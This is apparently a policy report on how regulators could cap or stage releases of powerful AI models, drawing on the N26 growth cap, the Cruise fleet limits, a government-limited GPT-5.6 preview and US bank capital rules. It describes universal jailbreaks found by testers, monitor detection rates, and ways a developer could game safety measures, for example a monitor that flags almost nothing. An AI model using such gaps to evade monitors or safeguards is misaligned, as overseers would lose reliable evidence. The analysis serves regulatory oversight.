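| May 2021 | BaFin orders better monitoring and customer checks, and appoints a special commissioner |
| June 2021 | BaFin fines N26 €4.25 million for late reports of suspicious transactions |
| October 2021 | BaFin caps new customers and mortgage lending |
| May 2024 | N26 discloses a fine of €9.2 million for reporting failures in 2022 |
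| June 2024 | The cap ends |
| December 2025 | BaFin announces new restrictions, including on Dutch mortgages |

BaFin tried milder measures first. BaFin's *N26 GmbH* (2019) set deadlines for clearing the backlogs and required the bank to put its procedures in writing. Two years later, BaFin still found deficiencies in monitoring and customer checks. The autumn order dealt with shortcomings in risk management, particularly of computer systems and outsourcing, which BaFin attributed to the bank's rapid growth.

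BaFin fined the bank to punish its late reports, but imposed the cap to reduce risk and let the bank put more of its resources into identifying customers and spotting suspicious payments. The order also limited mortgage-backed lending to €500 million. A cap on customer numbers would not have controlled that risk, because one mortgage can be worth more than thousands of current accounts.

Banking Dive reported in 2021, citing the Financial Times, that N26 had been taking in an average of 170,000 new customers a month. N26 said at the time that it had agreed to a maximum of 50,000 to 70,000. BaFin's order set the cap at 50,000, about 70% below the earlier average. At its old pace, the bank would have gained between 3.5 and 4 million more sign-ups by the time the cap ended.

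Most of those people would have been harmless. FF News cites a Handelsblatt report of about 1,600 N26 accounts, opened between May 2019 and July 2021, that fraudsters appear to have used for fake shops and eBay scams. N26 had 3.7 million revenue-generating customers in 2021, or roughly 2,300 for each reported account. There were probably more fraudulent accounts than those reported, but a cap on new customers would not have closed any that were already open.

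### What the cap cost and how it ended

The cap cost N26 far more than the fines did. N26 (2024) said it spent more than €100 million on compliance, infrastructure and staff over two years. Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024) reported that the bank's growth stalled and that its losses rose by 24% in 2022, to €213.4 million, partly because of the compliance spending. According to Banking Dive (2024), Valentin Stalf, then the chief executive, told the Financial Times that the restriction had cost "billions" by lowering the company's valuation. He had an interest in giving a high figure, and valuations fall for many reasons. He also said that competitors had not divided up the market in the meantime.

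The cap did not fix N26's reporting at once. N26 (2024) acknowledged that its €9.2 million fine concerned shortcomings in its reports of suspicious activity in 2022, when the cap was already in force. A regulator that caps an AI developer should expect the original failing to continue for a while, and should not take another late report as proof that the cap is useless.

The cap also outlasted the order that introduced it. In a statement on an updated money-laundering order of March 2023, N26 said that it had fulfilled the autumn 2021 order and that this order had expired. Vixio reported that BaFin kept the cap "to reduce risk" while the money-laundering measures continued. In effect, the cap was now a response to a different failing. BaFin may have been right to keep it, but a company in that position needs to know which failing it must fix to get the limit lifted.

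BaFin loosened the cap on N26 before removing it. Financial IT's *N26 Welcomes BaFin’s Lift of Its Growth Restriction* (2024) gives the last limit as 60,000 new customers a month. The cap ended on 1 June 2024, but according to Banking Dive, BaFin could reimpose it during a period of close exchange that ran to the end of the year. N26's annual report for 2024, *Zusammengefasster Lagebericht und Jahresabschluss*, says that the special commissioner's mandate ended on 31 December, so BaFin could watch the bank grow without the cap for seven months while the commissioner was still in place.

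The number of revenue-earning customers rose by 14% that year, while deposits rose by a third, from €7.8 billion to €10.4 billion. Traffic on an AI service can likewise grow much faster than the number of customers.

### What followed at N26

A special audit in 2024, the year the cap ended, found new problems, which BaFin described as "serious deficiencies" in risk and complaint management and in how the bank organised its lending (Banking Dive, 2025). In December 2025 BaFin announced another special monitor, additional capital requirements and a ban on new mortgages in the Netherlands. Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025) notes that the bank had by then spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls.

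BaFin had limited N26's mortgage business to €500 million in 2021. The bank's annual reports show €661 million of mortgage loans at the end of 2023, €1.21 billion a year later and €1.96 billion at the end of 2025. N26 had improved its defences against money laundering, as the cap on customers was meant to encourage, but its lending grew faster than its ability to manage it. An AI developer under a user cap could similarly repair its hacking filters and then expand a medical service whose controls are as poor as the filters were. A regulator that lifts a cap should therefore look at the developer's other fast-growing products as well as the one that failed.

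N26 survived the restrictions. Its *Zusammengefasster Lagebericht und Konzernabschluss* reports a profit of €1.6 million for 2025 and 16% more revenue-earning customers than the year before. According to Sifted, Stalf stepped down as chief executive in 2025, after reports that investors were unhappy with the bank's regulatory troubles.

BaFin's reasoning about resources applies to AI only in part. A bank has to identify every new customer, so admitting fewer gives its staff more time for the backlog. Ordinary chatbot sign-ups take almost no staff time, so capping them would free very few people to work on safeguards. The reasoning applies much better to a tier that vets its applicants. Suppose five reviewers can each examine ten applications properly in a day, or about 1,000 a month in total. If 3,000 arrive every month, the reviewers will either fall behind or spend only a third of the proper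 time on each. A monthly cap of 1,000 admissions, raised as the developer hires and trains more reviewers, would remove the pressure to approve people without checking them.

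## Ordering a staged rollout

A regulator orders a staged rollout by raising a cap in steps as evidence comes in. OpenAI made the practice well known in AI with GPT-2, a text-writing model it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest. It published two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

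OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing progressively larger versions of the model, whereas most developers now gradually increase the number of users. Because OpenAI published the weights at each stage, it could pause the rollout but not reverse it. A regulator who wants to be able to narrow access as well as expand it therefore has to require developers to start with hosted access.

### What the regulator has to fix

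The order must specify how many people each stage admits, who they are, and how long the stage lasts. It must also state what the developer measures, which results move the release forward or back, and who decides. The plan below is a made-up example, in which a session means one conversation or one task given to an agent.

| Stage | Who gets in | Most users | Shortest length | Sessions needed before the next stage |
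|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hired testers and 50 vetted organisations | 5,000 | 4 weeks | 100,000 |
| 2 | A random draw from existing customers | 100,000 | 6 weeks | 1 million |
| 3 | Anyone on a waiting list | 2 million | 8 weeks | 10 million |
| 4 | Everyone | No limit | None | None |

The user limit reduces the harm a stage can do, and the session minimum ensures it produces enough evidence. The regulator should count only sessions by real customers, because a developer could reach any minimum with scripted ones.

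The limit should also count people rather than accounts or companies. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that customers who use OpenAI's API to serve many people can attach a safety identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. A regulator could make these identifiers compulsory during the early stages.

The plan takes at least 18 weeks, or about four months. Open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, so a much slower plan would restrict hacking abilities that anyone could already get by downloading an open model.

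The developer holds the data and has a commercial reason to interpret it favorably. The regulator could therefore have the developer report the counts, have an outside reviewer read a sample of sessions, and itself decide whether to allow the next stage. The regulator also needs a deadline, because if it never answers, it has in effect imposed a permanent cap. If the staged rollout is an ordinary precaution, the release could move forward unless, within ten working days, the regulator gives written reasons to hold it. If the developer has hidden incidents, the regulator could hold the release until it approves the next stage.

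### What a clean stage can show

Suppose every session has the same small probability *p* of a harmful event, and the sessions are independent. The chance of seeing no event in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* sessions without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After a stage of 100,000 sessions with no events, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If it were higher, a stage of that size would have no events less than 5% of the time. A popular model can reach 100 million sessions, which would produce 3,000 events at a rate of 3 in 100,000.

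The bound rises if the developer does find something.

| Events in 100,000 sessions | Upper bound on the rate, per 100,000 sessions | Possible events in 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 17,000 |

One event in the first stage raises the estimated risk by about half, which may not justify stopping the rollout. A stage with no events is also much less reassuring than it sounds. To be 95% sure of no more than 10 events in 100 million sessions, the regulator would need about 30 million event-free sessions, nearly a third of the total.

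The same arithmetic helps to set the size of each stage. If *n* clean sessions come before a stage *k* times as large, that stage could produce up to about 3*k* events, so tenfold growth could produce up to about 30. A regulator can therefore divide the number of events it could tolerate by three to find how many times larger the next stage may be. If it could tolerate 30 agents deleting the wrong database, the next stage may be ten times as large. If even one event would be a disaster, as with a biological weapon, the next stage could be at most a third the size of the last. No sequence of growing stages can rule out a harm like that, so the regulator has to rely on tests and safeguards instead.

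Staged rollouts detect common problems much better than rare ones. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, a sample of 1,000 legitimate requests will include about ten wrongful blocks, enough for a rough estimate of the rate within a day.

### Why the true risk can be higher

The bound applies to the people in the stage, during the stage. The rate after general release can be much higher.

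Someone who plans to use a model against a bank loses little by behaving well, or staying away, until scrutiny relaxes. A stage limited to vetted organisations also excludes most people who would misuse the model, so a clean record there is very weak evidence about misuse. Hired attackers can provide some of the missing evidence because they start attacking immediately. The order should require the developer to give them access in stage 1 and to report how long they took to get past the safeguards.

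Some harms take time to discover. Suppose events take 60 days on average to be discovered, some less and many more. If a stage lasts 13 days and events happen throughout it, only about a tenth will have been discovered by the last day. The bound then rises tenfold, so 100,000 apparently clean sessions are consistent with up to about 30,000 events in 100 million. A longer stage helps. The developer can also keep checking the early users after the release moves to the next stage, and return to the earlier stage if it finds something.

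Early users can also differ from later ones. Suppose a model harms a teenager in one of every 1,000 sessions that teenagers hold with it, and the first stage admits only adults at software companies. That stage will show none of these harms, however long it runs. If teenagers later account for 5% of 100 million sessions, the model will cause harm in about 5,000 sessions, more than the 3,000 estimated as an upper bound. The random draw in stage 2 is meant to prevent this mistake.

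Developers can reduce the problem by simulating a model's use before release. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, its previous model, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of its GPT-5.6 models, write a new final reply to each. It then used automatic labels to count the replies that broke its rules, and forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The test used ordinary users' conversations without exposing those users to the new model. But OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it train on their data, and left out those with images or other media. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5 itself, the forecast was typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare problems. The method also can't show how an attacker would adapt, because it replays only a single reply.

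Finally, the developer can count only the events it detects. OpenAI tested its monitoring for GPT-5.6 on a deliberately difficult set of examples, and the monitoring flagged 80.6% of those involving hacking. If a developer catches 80% of real events, the bound rises from 3,000 to about 3,700. If skilled attackers cause the events it misses, those events may also be the most harmful.

A developer that changes the model or its safeguards between stages also weakens the earlier evidence. The regulator could allow small repairs but restart the session count after any change that makes the model more capable or loosens its filters.

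### When to hold or go back

A rule that stops the rollout after any harmful event can stop a model that the regulator considers acceptable. Suppose the regulator accepts one event per million sessions, and a model meets that standard exactly. In a stage of a million sessions, the model has a 63% chance of causing at least one event and being stopped. A rule that requires four events would stop this model only about 2% of the time, but would still stop a model ten times as dangerous 99% of the time.

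After a single grave event, the regulator can pause the rollout and investigate. During the pause, existing users keep access but the developer admits no new ones. Moving the rollout back to an earlier stage takes the model away from people who have started to rely on it, so the order should require the developer to keep the older model running for them.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, accepted a scale limit after a crash. In August 2023, about a week after a California agency let Cruise charge for rides around the clock in San Francisco, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. A different agency, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, asked the company to halve its fleet while the department investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

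On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the department suspended the company's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

Halving a fleet should roughly halve its accidents, but it doesn't change how each remaining car drives. The cut could not have fixed the fault that made a car pull over with someone underneath it. The suspension also addressed whether the department could believe what the company told it, a problem unrelated to scale. An order for an AI developer should list a false or incomplete report as a reason to go back a stage, even when the event counts look good.

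### The GPT-5.6 preview

In June 2026, two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

An unnamed source told Axios that the government acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and the administration wanted to be sure the companies had adequate safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a voluntary testing process, but they hadn't finished it.

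OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that OpenAI shared names with the government, which gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. The companies could use GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not through ChatGPT.

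OpenAI had been showing the government the model for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected a limit of around 20 customers or government approval of each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected publicly while complying. It wrote that it did not want the government deciding who gets access as the "long-term default", because this keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks.

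OpenAI's case for wide release rests partly on its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at finding and repairing software flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If so, wide release helps defenders more than attackers. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and pieces of an attack but didn't complete one by itself. But in AISI's tests, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, against two of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI judged that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security once inside, though real networks are larger and more complicated than the simulation. The argument for wide release is therefore stronger for browser makers than for a small firm without a security team.

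The government assigned its tests to CAISI, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the rollout. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) could not immediately verify this. OpenAI released all three GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* notes that the executive order asks companies to let the government review their strongest models for 30 days before release, although OpenAI's earlier demonstrations may have covered some of that time.

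### What OpenAI published about the preview

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards hold back misuse and whether legitimate users can still work normally. Testing with 20 approved companies can show only the second. Suppose each company had 100 people who ran 50 sessions a day, for a total of 1.3 million sessions in 13 days. If no misuse occurred, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at about 230 events per 100 million sessions. But intent to cause harm varies by customer, not by session, so the preview had only 20 observations of it. If all 20 companies behaved well, the same rule would still allow up to about 15% of companies to be dangerous, even if the government had picked the 20 at random.

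OpenAI published a system card, its report on a model's abilities and safety, when the preview opened (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026) and another at general release. Comparing the two gives some idea of what the company learned in between.

| | Preview card, 26 June | Release card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking examples that the monitoring flagged | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Results of outside attempts to break the safeguards | None in the safeguards section | Results from four private testing organisations and AISI |
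| Strictness of the hacking safeguards | No comparison in the summary | About ten times as much potentially harmful activity blocked as with earlier models |
| Blocked users | No remedy in the summary | May retry on a less capable model |

The share flagged hardly changed. The tenfold figure is hard to interpret because "potentially harmful" activity includes legitimate security work. OpenAI accepted that its stricter safeguards would get in the way of harmless users and promised to reduce the effect, but the release card's summary gives no figure for how much legitimate work they blocked in the preview. The summary and the sections on hacking and safeguards don't describe how the partners used the model or give CAISI's results, so outsiders can't tell from them whether anything in the preview changed the decision to release.

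AISI provided the most useful evidence. Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its hacking skill. OpenAI fixed those AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The four private organisations had been testing since 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and OpenAI said it had addressed all their findings before launch.

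If an order had made release conditional on AISI finding no universal jailbreak, GPT-5.6 could not have moved forward on 9 July. OpenAI would reply that every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and that it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Requiring that there be none would probably keep every frontier model in the first stage of its rollout. AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, which criminals can't. A regulator could instead require that testers without inside information need at least a stated number of hours to find a universal jailbreak, and raise that number for more dangerous models. Jailbreaks that take hours to find even with inside help may still be too easy to find, and OpenAI didn't report in its release card how long they would have taken without it.

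### Whether OpenAI could have refused

OpenAI described its participation as cooperation at the government's request. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The executive order rules out mandatory federal licensing. OpenAI was already working with officials before the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models.

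But by 26 June, OpenAI had seen the order against Anthropic take two models off the market entirely. Neither Axios nor Roytburg and Nolan report an explicit threat against OpenAI, and the company may not have needed one to comply. Its statement that the preview was the strongest path to wide release makes sense only if it expected a refusal to lead to something slower or worse.

A request is voluntary if the company can refuse and lose nothing that the government controls. By that test, the preview was voluntary in law but probably not in practice. Cruise was in a similar position in August 2023, because the department that asked it to halve its fleet also controlled its permits. Some such pressure is unavoidable whenever a regulator has real powers. An informal request can also be quicker and milder than an order, and OpenAI got its full release in under two weeks.

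The informality of the agreement harms people outside it. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who complains that it has no consistent rules. Critics also point out that there are no published criteria and no appeal, which would let officials favour some companies over others. A security firm that the government left off the list could not challenge its exclusion, because officially the government had made no decision.

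The preview settled only the size and make-up of the first stage, leaving open the other terms an order must fix. OpenAI promised general release "in the coming weeks" if further testing raised no concerns, but it did not say exactly how long the preview would last or which test results would delay the release. A regulator that prefers to ask before ordering could still put its request in writing, with reasons and an end date, and publish it when the preview opens. OpenAI could then have refused a specific proposal, and the companies left out would have known when to expect access.

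## How bank activity restrictions and brokered-deposit limits compare

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview began with about 20 customers and no published test for admitting more, because the company and the government settled the terms as they went. American bank supervisors face a similar decision when they restrict a bank that stays open, but two laws, prompt corrective action and the limits on brokered deposits, fix most of the terms beforehand. Both laws have been in force through two waves of bank failures, so their record offers some evidence on how well restrictions chosen in advance work.

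### The five capital categories

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits, which it owes to customers, and partly with its owners' capital. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures each depositor up to $250,000 per bank. When a bank's losses exceed its capital, the FDIC's Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay into, covers much of the rest. Under the U.S. Code, the sole purpose of prompt corrective action is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to that fund.

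The statute sorts banks into five categories and leaves nearly all the thresholds to the regulators. The table shows two of the ratios they use. In risk-weighted assets, a Treasury bond counts as zero and an ordinary business loan counts in full, while the leverage ratio compares capital with all assets regardless of risk. A bank's worst ratio determines its category.

| Category | Capital to risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | What follows without any decision by the regulator |
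|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No limits |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | No brokered deposits without a waiver; a cap on interest rates |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | A recovery plan, no growth, no new lines of business, no brokered deposits at all |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | The same, plus approval for executives' bonuses and raises |
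| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | (same test) | The same, plus a list of banned transactions and normally a receiver within 90 days |

The capital categories are close together. A bank with $1 billion of assets and a leverage ratio of 5% has $50 million of capital. If it loses about $30 million, or 3% of its assets, it falls from the top category to the bottom one. A lender with many bad construction loans can lose that much in a few months.

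### What an undercapitalised bank has to stop doing

An undercapitalised bank's average total assets in one quarter may not exceed the previous quarter's average. The bank can grow again only if the regulator has accepted its recovery plan, the growth fits the plan, and its capital ratio is rising fast enough to restore adequate capital within a reasonable time. It also needs approval to buy a company, open a branch or enter a new line of business.

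The bank generally has 45 days to submit a capital restoration plan, and the regulator generally has 60 days to act on it. The plan must state the capital the bank will reach each year and which activities it will carry on. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will comply, and is liable for up to 5% of the bank's assets.

Congress also barred any bank from paying a dividend, or a management fee to a controlling owner, if the payment would make the bank undercapitalised. This restriction applies before all the others because it covers healthy banks too.

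When a bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, or fails to produce an acceptable plan, the regulator must impose at least one measure from a list. It can order the bank to shrink, to alter or end any activity that poses excessive risk, or to dismiss directors and executives. A sale of new shares or a merger, tighter limits on dealings with affiliated companies, and a cap on interest rates all apply unless the regulator finds that they wouldn't help. The regulator may also use the list against any other undercapitalised bank if it finds that necessary.

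Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or a conservator. It can do something else only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why the alternative is better. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. A bank that still hasn't recovered after about nine months can avoid receivership only if it has positive net worth and is profitable or improving.

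A regulator can also downgrade a bank for bad conduct. If it finds the bank in an unsafe condition after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, it may treat the bank as if it were roughly one capital category lower. It can move a well-capitalised bank down to adequately capitalised, but no further.

### Brokered deposits and the cap on interest

A deposit broker places other people's money with banks, usually where it earns the most. American Banker's *FDIC reverses course on Trump-era brokered deposits and ILC rules* notes that such deposits are nicknamed "hot money" because they can leave as quickly as they came. A bank can raise hundreds of millions of dollars through brokers in weeks without opening a new branch.

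The Code of Federal Regulations' *Brokered deposits* lets a well-capitalised bank accept these deposits in any amount. An adequately capitalised bank needs a waiver, which the FDIC grants only if it finds that the deposits pose no undue risk, and can revoke at any time by written notice. An undercapitalised bank can't get a waiver.

The rule bars a bank from accepting, renewing or rolling over these deposits, but doesn't force the bank to repay them early. If a bank holds $600 million in one-year brokered deposits that mature evenly through the year, it loses about $50 million of them a month. An account that a broker can add to at any time may stay open as long as its balance doesn't rise and the broker brings in no new depositors.

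A weak bank could try to attract the same deposits without a broker by paying higher interest than other banks. The FDIC gives this as its reason for capping interest rates at every bank below the top capital category. It cannot waive the cap, although it can waive the limit on brokered deposits for an adequately capitalised bank.

For deposits with a fixed term, the national cap is either the national average rate plus 0.75 percentage points or 120% of the yield on a Treasury security of similar length plus 0.75 points, whichever is higher, according to the bankers' magazine CBAK (2026). The national average is the average rate that insured banks pay on a given type of deposit, weighted by each bank's share of domestic deposits (FDIC 2020). If banks pay 1.5% on average for one-year deposits and the Treasury yields 4%, the two figures are 2.25% and 5.55%, so a weak bank may offer up to 5.55%.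 This lets it compete for savers without bidding far above the market.

### Why a weak bank gambles

Insured depositors have little reason to care how their bank invests, because the FDIC will repay them even if the bank fails. Owners normally do care, but less so as they lose their capital.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and only $10 million of capital. It raises $500 million through a broker and lends it to property developers. The loans are equally likely to gain 20% or lose 30%, so the expected loss is $25 million.

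| Who | Loans gain $100 million | Loans lose $150 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of the weak bank, starting with $10 million | $110 million | $0 | $55 million |
| Insurance fund, if the weak bank bets | $0 | −$140 million | −$70 million |
| Owners of a strong bank, starting with $200 million | $300 million | $50 million | $175 million |

The owners of the strong bank would refuse this bet, because it would cut their $200 million to $175 million on average. The owners of the weak bank would take it, because they collect the gains and the insurance fund pays for nearly all the losses. A limit that applies only to banks with little capital therefore stops the banks most likely to make such bets.

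Congress made much of this automatic because, during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and many of them lost more money.

### What the restrictions have achieved

The restrictions seem to have encouraged banks to hold more capital. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques reported in 2001 that American banks raised their capital ratios after the 1991 law without taking on riskier loans to compensate. They estimated changes in capital and risk together, since each affects the other. But the economy was recovering and banks were also adjusting to new international capital rules, so it's hard to credit the law with the whole increase.

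The law did much less to limit losses once a crisis had begun. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law in 2011, after its use had grown tenfold. The GAO found that every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for lack of capital had cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through it.

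GAO's comparison suggests that the restrictions came too late for the banks that failed. GAO found that supervisors had often noticed problems well before capital fell, and it recommended that they consider further triggers tied to specific unsafe practices. The comparison doesn't show that the restrictions were useless, because it leaves out banks that raised capital and survived, and the two groups of failed banks may have differed in other ways.

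The FDIC's *Study on Core Deposits and Brokered Deposits* (2011) found that banks that relied more on brokered deposits were more likely to fail, and cost the deposit insurance fund more when they did. On average they also grew faster and had more bad loans. Risk-loving managers may choose brokered deposits because they want to grow fast, in which case a ban would remove one means of growth without making the managers more cautious. Heavy use of brokered deposits is a warning sign whether or not it causes failures.

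*Failing Banks* (2024), by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, finds a similar pattern over a much longer period, using records of most American commercial banks from 1863 onwards. Banks that later failed had mounting losses, shrinking capital and a growing reliance on expensive funding from outside their ordinary customers. These signs appeared in public accounts and predicted failure well. The results support a limit on such funding as an early precaution, but they don't show how many failures the limit itself has prevented.

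When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the current threshold for a material loss, the regulator's inspector general must review how the regulator supervised the bank. After the 2008 crisis, these reviews repeatedly described banks that had grown fast, concentrated on commercial property and relied on volatile deposits for funding.

A small difference in capital can determine whether a bank needs a waiver to take brokered deposits, as it did at IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender with about $32 billion of assets. The Treasury Department's inspector general reported that in May 2008 a supervisor allowed IndyMac to backdate $18 million of new capital, about 0.06% of its assets, to the end of March. That kept IndyMac in the top capital category on paper, so it could go on taking brokered deposits without a waiver. IndyMac failed in July and cost the deposit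 insurance fund more than $10 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed in the spring of 2023 without triggering the growth freeze or the limits on brokered deposits, because all three had last reported capital above the line for the top category. Silicon Valley Bank had roughly tripled in size in two years, almost entirely with deposits too large for insurance to cover. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, but its reported capital did not reflect most of that loss. On 9 March its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day.

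Uninsured depositors did pay attention to the risk in 2023, but too late and all at once. A capital ratio also depends on what the accounts record, so supervisors who wait for it to fall may miss a danger that is already visible elsewhere. For example, supervisors had criticised Silicon Valley Bank's management the year before it failed.

### Looser limits since 2025

Regulators and Congress have since made it easier for banks to avoid the restrictions. In 2024 the FDIC proposed a wider definition of brokered deposits. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, worried that deteriorating banks would use equally risky deposit arrangements outside the existing definition. The FDIC withdrew the proposal in March 2025.

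Congress then widened an exception for reciprocal deposits. If a business wants insurance on all of a $2 million deposit, its bank can place the money in insured amounts at other banks in a network and receive the same total from their customers. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act lets a bank treat far more of this money as unbrokered. The Act became law in July (Cooley, *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act*, 2026), and the FDIC's rule implementing the change applied from 1 September 2026 (Davis Polk, *FDIC issues Interim Final Rule on reciprocal deposits*, 2026).

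| Bank's total liabilities | Reciprocal deposits outside the definition, before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $200 million | $500 million |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $30 billion |

The new figures come from the formula in the U.S. Code's *Brokered deposits*. The exception used to require a rating of outstanding or good from examiners, who grade banks from 1 (strong) to 5. It now also covers well-capitalised banks rated 3, a grade that Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) calls unsatisfactory. A bank that drops out of the top category can't accept more of these deposits if they would raise its total above its average over the previous four quarters.

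Supervisors may also notice trouble later than before. Small banks can choose to report a single leverage ratio, and according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026), the required ratio fell from 9% to 8% in July 2026. A small bank that misses it has four quarters to recover instead of two. Qualifying banks with up to $6 billion of assets can go 18 months between on-site examinations, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). The asset limit was previously $3 billion.

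Examiners' grades also restrict banks. According to Morgan Lewis, a grade of 3, 4 or 5 limits a bank's transactions and raises its insurance charges. In May 2026 the agencies proposed to base these grades more narrowly on material financial risk and give less weight to the quality of management. One critic objected that financial materiality is a lagging indicator, while an examiner can look ahead. Silicon Valley Bank's case supports this objection, since weaknesses in its management showed before weaknesses in its capital. The banks' complaint about the management grade also has some force, because examiners had used it as a catch-all for vague criticisms, which are hard to fix.

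### The comparison, point by point

| Point | Weakened banks | AI developers under a narrowing order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capital ratios that banks report every quarter | Test results, incidents or broken duties, with no common measure |
| Automatic or discretionary | Some limits follow from the category; the regulator picks the rest | The regulator chooses everything case by case |
| What it cuts off | Growth, new business, brokered deposits, dividends | Downloads, features, users, speed of launch |
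| Who bears the cost | Owners, managers and would-be borrowers | Owners, current customers and people who can't sign up |
| Reversibility | Limits end when capital recovers | Depends on the order, except that nobody can recall published weights |
| Incentive before the trigger | Hold spare capital, or dress up the accounts | Improve safeguards, or look less hard for failures |

Automatic limits protect against favouritism as well as leniency, because an official who wants to spare a friendly bank or punish a hostile one has little choice about the growth freeze. Critics of the GPT-5.6 preview feared such favouritism, and a rule that took effect at a stated test result would have addressed their concern. But the IndyMac case shows that a determined supervisor could still manipulate the measurement that triggers the limits.

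Most customers lose nothing when a bank is barred from growing. Insured depositors keep their accounts, and new customers can open similar ones at another bank. But a customer who loses access to the AI model that is best at hacking may find no equal substitute, and a firm that built a product on that model may lose the product. AI regulators therefore have more reason than bank regulators to start by limiting new business. Bank law also favors this order, since the limit on growth takes effect automatically, while the regulator has to decide whether to order a bank to shrink.

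The banks' timetable is too slow to copy. A bank has 45 days to write its plan and the regulator has 60 days to consider it, or 105 days in total. Open models have recently taken four to seven months to match the hacking skill of closed ones, so half or more of the useful period could pass before the regulator approved a plan.

The banking rule on bad conduct would transfer well to AI developers. If a developer concealed two incidents but outside testers considered its model sound, the regulator could lower it one step and impose the mildest restriction, such as a freeze on new users. The regulator couldn't shut down the whole service for a reporting failure alone. As in banking, the developer would get notice and a hearing first.

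### What could stand in for the capital ratio

Capital is a useful trigger because almost every kind of loss eventually reduces it and because outside accountants check the figures. Congress extended this approach to credit unions, which belong to their members and can't sell shares. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* requires a system "comparable" to the one for banks. Extending it was fairly easy because credit unions also have assets and debts, so their capital can be calculated. AI developers have no such figure for safety.

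| Possible measure | What it would show | How a developer could improve it without being safer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that outside testers need to find a universal jailbreak | How well safeguards resist misuse | Block the known testers' methods |
| Serious incidents per million sessions | Harm already done | Detect fewer of them |
| Share of agents' activity under monitoring | Control over a model's own actions | Run a monitor that flags almost nothing |
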